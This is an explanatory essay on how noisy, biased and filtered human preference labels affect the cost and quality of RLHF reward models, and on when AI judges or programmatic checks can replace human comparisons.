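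Training methods that correct for random errors can fail on biased ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares labels flipped at random with labels flipped according to answer length. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped according to length, a method designed to cope with noise did worse than plain DPO, while the paper's own method held up better.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the probability that each pair's label is wrong, from the length of the answers, how predictable the text is, and how far apart the model places the two answers. If that probability is above one half, training can treat the label as reversed. This works only if the estimates are accurate, and the labels alone may not show whether people preferred a long answer or merely skimmed it.

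### How much disagreement is honest?

Buyers rarely know the error rate, so they often look at agreement rates instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's screened contractors for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who didn't take the screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time.

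Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time in around 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were unrepresentative. They had checked samples of the crowdworkers' writing rather than selecting workers for the quality of their labels. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and hoped that variety would make up for the lack of filtering.

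Agreement also depends on the question. In *RMB* (2024), a test set for reward models, student annotators agreed 70% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 86% on which was less harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the researchers and Scale's labellers each picked the best of four texts, so guessing would give 25% agreement. They made the same choice 46% of the time for summaries of Reddit posts and 38% for a task about positive sentiment.

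To see what these figures could mean, suppose careful people would agree with each other at a rate g, and each label also has an independent chance e of being wrong. The observed agreement rate is then

½ + (1 − 2e)²(g − ½).

The squared term is the same as in the cost formula, so an agreement rate can be turned directly into a cost once we assume a value for g. For InstructGPT's 72.6%, the results are:

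| If careful people would agree | Error rate | Labels needed per error-free label |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 16% | 2.2 |
| 80% of the time | 7% | 1.3 |
| 73% of the time | Under 1% | 1.0 |

OpenAI may therefore have lost more than half the value of its labels to errors, or almost none. The true figure is probably in between. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on summaries 73% of the time, but they make mistakes too. If they would have agreed about 80% of the time without mistakes, honest differences account for 20 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement.

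Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, write that 20% to 40% of the pairs in real datasets are usually noisy. This is close to the disagreement rates above, so many of the labels counted as noise may be sincere. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that collecting more data is unlikely to resolve the underlying uncertainty in human preferences. If people split 60–40 over two responses, more labels will only show that split more clearly.

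Disagreement also tends to grow as models improve. Anthropic's final reward model matched 74% of crowdworkers' choices between answers from its earliest model, but only 67% between answers from its later RLHF models. Two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one, so a developer with a strong model pays for more comparisons that are hard to judge.

### How filtering produces high agreement

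Some recent datasets show much higher agreement, largely because their makers discarded the disagreements. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia bought judgements from Scale AI, with three to five annotators for each pair. The raw labels scored 0.489 on a weighted version of kappa, in which large differences count more than small ones.

They then kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart. This raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping another 22%, where the average judgement was a tie, raised it to 0.878.

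Nvidia kept about 70% of the original pairs, or 7,118. It had bought three to five judgements per original pair, which works out to roughly four to seven for every pair it could use in training. At an illustrative $3 per judgement, each usable pair would cost $13 to $21.

A successor dataset reached 0.890 after similar filtering. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) credits strict hiring and quality control as well as the filtering. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, and those who judged scientific questions needed a relevant degree.

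Agreement is much lower without such filtering. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) calculated a kappa of 0.268 for one dataset of real users' requests. The figure was 0.389 for an earlier set of HelpSteer2 judgements, in which people rated each answer separately.

Filtering makes the remaining labels cleaner, but it also removes the pairs of answers on which people honestly disagree. The reward model is then trained on few pairs in which both answers are about equally good.

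### One judgement or three?

Nie and colleagues tested whether Meta needed several judgements of each pair to train reward models for its AI characters. Three annotators judged every pair in a sample from user traffic. The researchers then built three training sets: one with only the unanimous pairs, one with all the labels (including contradictory ones), and one with a single label chosen at random for each pair.

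They scored the reward models against two sets of test labels. The figures below are for reward models that score each answer separately.

| Training labels | Accuracy on single test labels | Accuracy on unanimous test labels |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new labels | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

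Single labels were as good as unanimous ones for training, although they would have cost a third as much to collect. But they were poor for testing. All three models improved by about four points when tested on the unanimous pairs, but by at most 1.2 points when tested on the single labels. A second type of model, which reads both answers together, gained five to six points on the unanimous pairs and about two on the single labels.

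A developer can therefore buy one judgement per pair for most of its training data and spend the savings on a smaller, carefully checked test set. Nie and colleagues warn that this may not apply to factual tasks, because they asked which answer was more engaging, a question on which people can legitimately differ.

Results from OpenAI's earlier summary project support the same choice. Stiennon and colleagues found that a majority vote of three labellers matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one labeller. If every mismatch were a random error, labelling three different pairs once each would give about twice as much information as labelling one pair three times.

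The majority would have reached 81% if all pairs had been equally hard and the labellers' errors had been independent. It fell short, probably because some pairs were hard for everyone and the labellers shared tastes that the researchers didn't have.

### Flipping labels on purpose

In several recent experiments, researchers added errors to existing datasets to measure how much worse the trained model became. Wang, Liu and colleagues flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in a dataset of dialogues and a dataset of summaries, then trained reward models on the results. A language model wrote 20 answers to each prompt, the reward model chose the best, and GPT-5 compared it with the language model's ordinary answer. A win rate of 50% means the reward model didn't help.

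| Model and task | No added flips | 20% | 40% | 40%, with a corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, dialogue | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3B, summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 1.7B, dialogue | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% | 58.2% |
| Qwen 1.7B, summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% | 71.6% |

By the cost formula, flipping 40% of the labels removes 96% of their information. The answers that Llama's reward models chose still won about 70% of the time, so the datasets probably held far more labels than the models needed to learn the basics. On dialogue, using the smaller Qwen model was worse than using no reward model.

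Xu, Ye and colleagues cite an earlier finding that raising the flip rate by ten percentage points can cut a model's win rate by 30%. None of these reward models lost nearly that much, even at a 20% flip rate, so the damage varies with the model and the task. Beating a weak starting model is also a fairly easy test, and it doesn't show whether errors spoil the finer distinctions that a leading developer pays for.

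The corrected loss reduces the influence of labels that the reward model finds very surprising. It is

loss = −log[(exp(gap) + a) / (exp(gap) + 1)],

where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and a = e / (1 − e). If a is zero, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. When the chosen answer scores three points below the rejected one, the ordinary loss pushes the gap with a force of 0.95 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. With an assumed error rate of 20%, the corrected loss pushes with a force of only 0.12, so a careless click on an easy pair does much less harm.

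Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that their method still works if the developer overestimates the error rate. They assume that every pair has one right answer, and when that is true, the method can correct wrong labels. But if people really are split 60–40 and the developer sets the assumed error rate, e, to 40%, the method would treat the split as unanimous agreement plus mistakes and erase the minority preference.

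No published method makes random labeling errors harmless. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset, and every method it tested performed worse, including those designed for noisy labels.

### What a dataset costs

A vendor's fee for a comparison covers the contractor's pay as well as recruitment, training, review and profit. Researchers who hire people directly can avoid some of these costs. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023) paid people about 44 cents per comparison, or $35 for 80. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, paid annotators with degrees $16 an hour. Neither figure includes a vendor's other costs or profit.

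At the hourly rates platforms advertised in 2026, a worker would earn about $1 to $67 for ten minutes of work, depending on country and profession. The developer would pay more.

Raising contractors' pay can add little to the buyer's costs, because pay is only part of the price. Suppose a contractor earns $3 per comparison, the vendor adds another $3, and 20% of the labels are wrong. The buyer then pays $6 per comparison, or $16.70 for the equivalent of one error-free label. If paying the contractor $1 more allows enough extra time to halve the error rate, the price per comparison rises to $7, but the cost of the equivalent of one error-free label falls to $10.90.

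Discarded data raises the cost further. In Lambert's example of a $500,000 contract, the early batches are partly for calibration. If the six weekly batches are equally large and the buyer rejects half of the first two, each label it keeps costs 20% more. Lambert says a team hopes to see its model visibly improve by the fourth or fifth week. A team without enough RLHF experience may miss that goal and still have to keep collecting data until the contract ends. Lambert expects that developers "waste" millions of dollars on preference data that never reaches a final model.

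Llama 2, from 2023, gives an idea of the scale. At the illustrative $6 each, its 1.4 million comparisons would cost $8.4 million.

A smaller, more carefully collected dataset can train a better reward model than a large one. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compares reward models based on Llama 3 70B and trained on different datasets, using a test of picking the better of two fairly good answers. Models trained on Anthropic's 2022 data, on OpenAssistant or on the first HelpSteer dataset scored no more than 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%, although HelpSteer2 has less than a tenth as many pairs as Anthropic's dataset. Label quality is probably only part of the reason, since the older datasets also contain answers from weaker models.

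### What AI judges get right

A language model can judge two 400-word answers and explain its choice for about one cent, at illustrative prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Asking again with the answers in the opposite order brings the total to about two cents, compared with $6 for the human label above.

A model that favors long answers will favor them every time, so its errors behave more like the biased labels than the random ones. If its errors were random, even a model with an error rate of 40% would be inexpensive to use, because the 25 labels needed to match one error-free label would cost about 50 cents.

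The first large datasets of AI feedback, UltraFeedback and Nectar, came out in late 2023 and used GPT-4 in place of human annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* acknowledges that GPT-4's labels were better than poor human ones. But GPT-4 scored only 86.0% on RewardBench, a test for reward models, well behind the best reward models trained on human labels. It also tended to prefer its own answers, and OpenAI's terms restricted what companies could do with the data.

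Newer models can match people's average judgement better than an individual person does. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people recruited through Prolific scored 900 chatbot responses on how well they supported the user's agency. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the average human score more closely (0.583, where 1 is perfect agreement) than individual people agreed with the average of the others (0.320). Where o3 and the crowdworkers differed, the researchers tended to side with o3, and suggested that the crowdworkers lacked knowledge of the subject or hadn't spent enough time.

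Part of that advantage comes from the comparison itself. One person's score includes that person's mistakes and unusual opinions, while a consistent model's scores may be close to the average without the model understanding the answer any better. The same can happen with a reward model trained on noisy labels. Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers who labeled its training data did.

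AI judges may also do better because people have helped them. In *HREF*, individual annotators agreed with the others 67.0% of the time on which of two answers was better. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 66.2% by itself and 69.4% with a method that also used answers written by people. The annotators hadn't seen those written answers, which gave the model an advantage.

Some tests also leave out the hard cases. *RMB* compared AI judges with people on a set where all three annotators had agreed. The agreement rates ranged from 76% to 98%, depending on the method and the kind of judgement, but they don't show how well the judges do on pairs that people disagree about.

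### Who checks the judge?

If one model supplies the labels and another tests the result, they may share a bias that the test doesn't reveal. For example, *HelpSteer3-Preference* points out that GPT-4 had determined the correct answers to some of RewardBench's harder questions, which favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. A high score could partly reflect preferences that the reward model shared with GPT-4.

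The label-flipping experiment has a similar weakness. GPT-5 decided which answers won, so the win rates measure how often GPT-5 judged the trained model's answers better.

Defenders of AI feedback can reply that human data has the same problem. In 2019, OpenAI's researchers called it "perilous" to use Scale's labellers to evaluate a model that Scale's labellers had trained. People share biases too, as the broken links in Anthropic's dataset show. An AI judge's biases are also easier to study, because a developer can cheaply show the judge thousands of pairs that differ only in length, layout or order.

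Developers can manage some biases, such as the one caused by the order of the answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, people chose the second answer about five percentage points more often than the first. The paper cites a 2023 study in which the position bias of GPT-4 and Claude was between 25% and 75%. That study is old, and developers can expose the bias in any model by asking it twice with the answers swapped.

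This works for biases the developer has thought of. To discover the others, the developer needs judgements from people who don't share them. Those people have to judge the answers before seeing the model's verdict, because otherwise they may just accept it.

### Sending people only the hard pairs

Developers can combine human and AI feedback by letting a model label the easy pairs and sending the rest to people. At $6 each, human labels for 100,000 pairs would cost $600,000. If a model labels every pair for two cents each and people judge only the hardest 10%, the total is $62,000.

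*RLTHF* (2025) uses a reward model's scores to choose which pairs people should label. When the method starts from existing human data, pairs with wrong labels look much like pairs that are hard to judge, so the errors can spread into later rounds of training.

The researchers therefore replaced the human labels with the model's wherever the two differed, which was 25% of labels in Anthropic's dataset and 20% in a dataset of summaries. Models trained with DPO on the changed labels improved more than those trained on the originals, which suggests that the changes corrected more errors than they introduced. But the paper's other experiments then used the changed labels as ground truth, so those experiments are a less independent check on the model.

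Language models can also assist human judges, as they did for Skywork-Reward-V2. This saves less money because a person still handles every pair.

If people judge only the hard pairs, the model may still be confidently wrong on pairs it rates as easy. A developer can look for these errors by having people also judge a random sample of the easy pairs. A sample of 1,000 would cost another $6,000.

The people who judge the sampled pairs have to be very accurate. If the model is wrong on 5% of the easy pairs and the people are independently wrong on 10%, they will disagree on 14%. Even a perfect model would show 10% disagreement, so the human mistakes would hide most of the model's. The developer therefore needs several careful judgements of each pair, for the same reason that Nie and colleagues needed unanimous labels to measure their progress.

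### Where developers no longer need a preference

For some tasks, a program can check the answer. It can compare a model's solution to a maths problem with the known result, or run the model's code against tests. Lambert's example is a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence has to start with the letter g. Such checks cost almost nothing and, if the test is sound, make no random errors.

Developers can use these results directly as rewards, or pair a correct answer with an incorrect one to make a comparison. *HelpSteer3-Preference* notes that recent work has done this for mathematics, logic and competitive programming. But no program can tell whether a story is engaging, so *HelpSteer3-Preference* still relies on human feedback for such tasks.

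Even code needs some human judgement. A program can test whether the code works, but Nvidia also asked its programmers to assess whether it had enough comments and followed an established style. They and the other annotators could search the web but weren't allowed to use language models. Reward models trained on this dataset's roughly 40,000 pairs beat the previous best by about ten percentage points on two harder tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

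OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists in 2025, despite having the strongest language models, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues also took this as a sign that human labels are valuable. Hiring alone is weak evidence that developers still buy comparisons, because much of today's human data consists of prompts and difficult tasks, according to Lambert. But Anthropic mentioned "preference selection" in July 2026, which shows that at least one leading developer still does. Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models.
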